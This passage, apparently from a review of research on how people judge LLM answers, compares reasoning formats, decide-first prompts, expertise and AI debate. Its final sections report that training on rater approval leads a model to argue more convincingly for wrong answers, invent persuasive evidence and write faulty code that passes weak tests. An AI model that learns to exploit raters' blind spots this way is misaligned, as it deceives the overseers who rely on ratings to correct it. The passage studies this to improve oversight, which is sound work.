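The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of these groups. The second column is better evidence, since a student can't find the false step just by assuming the solution is wrong. But the new formats combined several changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the division into steps, the colours and the summary. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the false step and response time, which is unlikely to be right for all three.

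*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a later study, found nearly the opposite. People did best with plain step-by-step text, finding the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly objecting to 7.7% of sound reasoning, although it wasn't the format they liked most. Together, the two studies suggest that clear steps can help, but they give little reason to prefer diagrams.

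Shortening a rationale helps the rater reach the false step. If the fifteen steps in the worked example took 750 words instead of 1,500, she could read all of them in three minutes. But a writer who halves the length may cut premises as well as padding, and Park and colleagues' readers noticed missing premises least. The safest cuts are repetition and background that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

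### Deciding first and knowing the subject

Raters could also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this with other ways of making people think. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

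When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three prompts to think, this rose to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The prompts reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. Over all the meals, however, the prompts made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so they seem to have made people do worse when the AI was right, which offset the gain when it was wrong.

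Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people high in need for cognition benefited more, but the support for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the prompts raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. The low scorers' rise was small enough to be due to chance. The share who chose the right ingredient, regardless of replacement, rose in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The prompts may have got everyone to look at the plate, while only people who enjoy thinking went on to compare the replacements.

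Raters who decide on an answer before reading the AI's rationale have a reason to skip the rationale if the AI agrees with them. If it disagrees, they may defend their own answer, as Tetlock's participants did after stating their views. These problems would matter less if raters worked out only what a correct answer must include before reading.

Knowing the subject should help a rater more than any prompt, because she is more likely to notice a false step. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that novices followed the AI too much, while experts sometimes rejected advice that was right. Written reasoning made people more willing to accept both right and wrong suggestions. Experts who reject right answers would also mislead a developer, but by rating the AI too low instead of too high.

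### Hearing the other side

In their last condition, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim, which tests whether an opposing argument protects people from wrong explanations. It raised accuracy by 21 points where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where the explanation was right. If those effects stayed the same for other models, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only when the model is right on fewer than 60% of claims. ChatGPT was right on 78%, so adding the opposing argument lowered accuracy overall.

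Debates in which each side can answer the other have done better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AIs or a conversation with one AI that argued for an assigned side. Among people who began with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single AI lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. But opposing arguments help most when the single adviser is unreliable, and an AI that must argue an assigned side may be wrong much more often than an ordinary assistant.

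Debates can also fit into a few minutes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, to hold the human judges' attention. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read the whole exchange in under two and a half minutes. An opponent who knows the subject can use those words to point out the one false step in fifteen, so the rater doesn't have to search for it, though she still has to decide which side is right about it.

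### How raters differ from an audience

Petty and Cacioppo's students reported their attitudes toward an exam, and no attitude was the correct one. Raters often judge answers that are right or wrong, so responding to the quality of the reasoning can be a mistake. For example, a rater who marks a correct answer wrong because its rationale is bad has made an error, even though her response would count as careful reading in a persuasion experiment.

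Raters may also know that a machine wrote the answer and have some idea how often it is right. Relying on the source can then be a good policy. Si and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations, but always agreeing with ChatGPT would have made them right about 78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues' participants overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. It may be sensible for someone who only wants the answer to rely on the model and accept some wrong answers, but a rater who always agrees gives the developer no information.

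The third difference is that a model can learn which errors raters catch. Experimenters write weak arguments that careful readers will see through, but training on approval tends to remove those arguments. Suppose raters catch 80% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones. If 60% of a model's wrong rationales have an obvious flaw and the rest have a subtle one, raters catch 52% of the wrong rationales. If training reduces the share with an obvious flaw to 10%, the same raters catch 17% with the same effort.

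Wen and colleagues found that before training, their reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. By Petty and Cacioppo's definition, a wrong rationale is a strong argument if it persuades careful readers, so their theory predicts that closer reading would make people more likely to accept it.

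Checks that don't depend on how the rationale reads can still expose such errors, if they are thorough enough. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests the students wrote, while the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first test. The researchers identified the faulty programs using a larger set of about 34 tests per problem, which people had written without a time limit.
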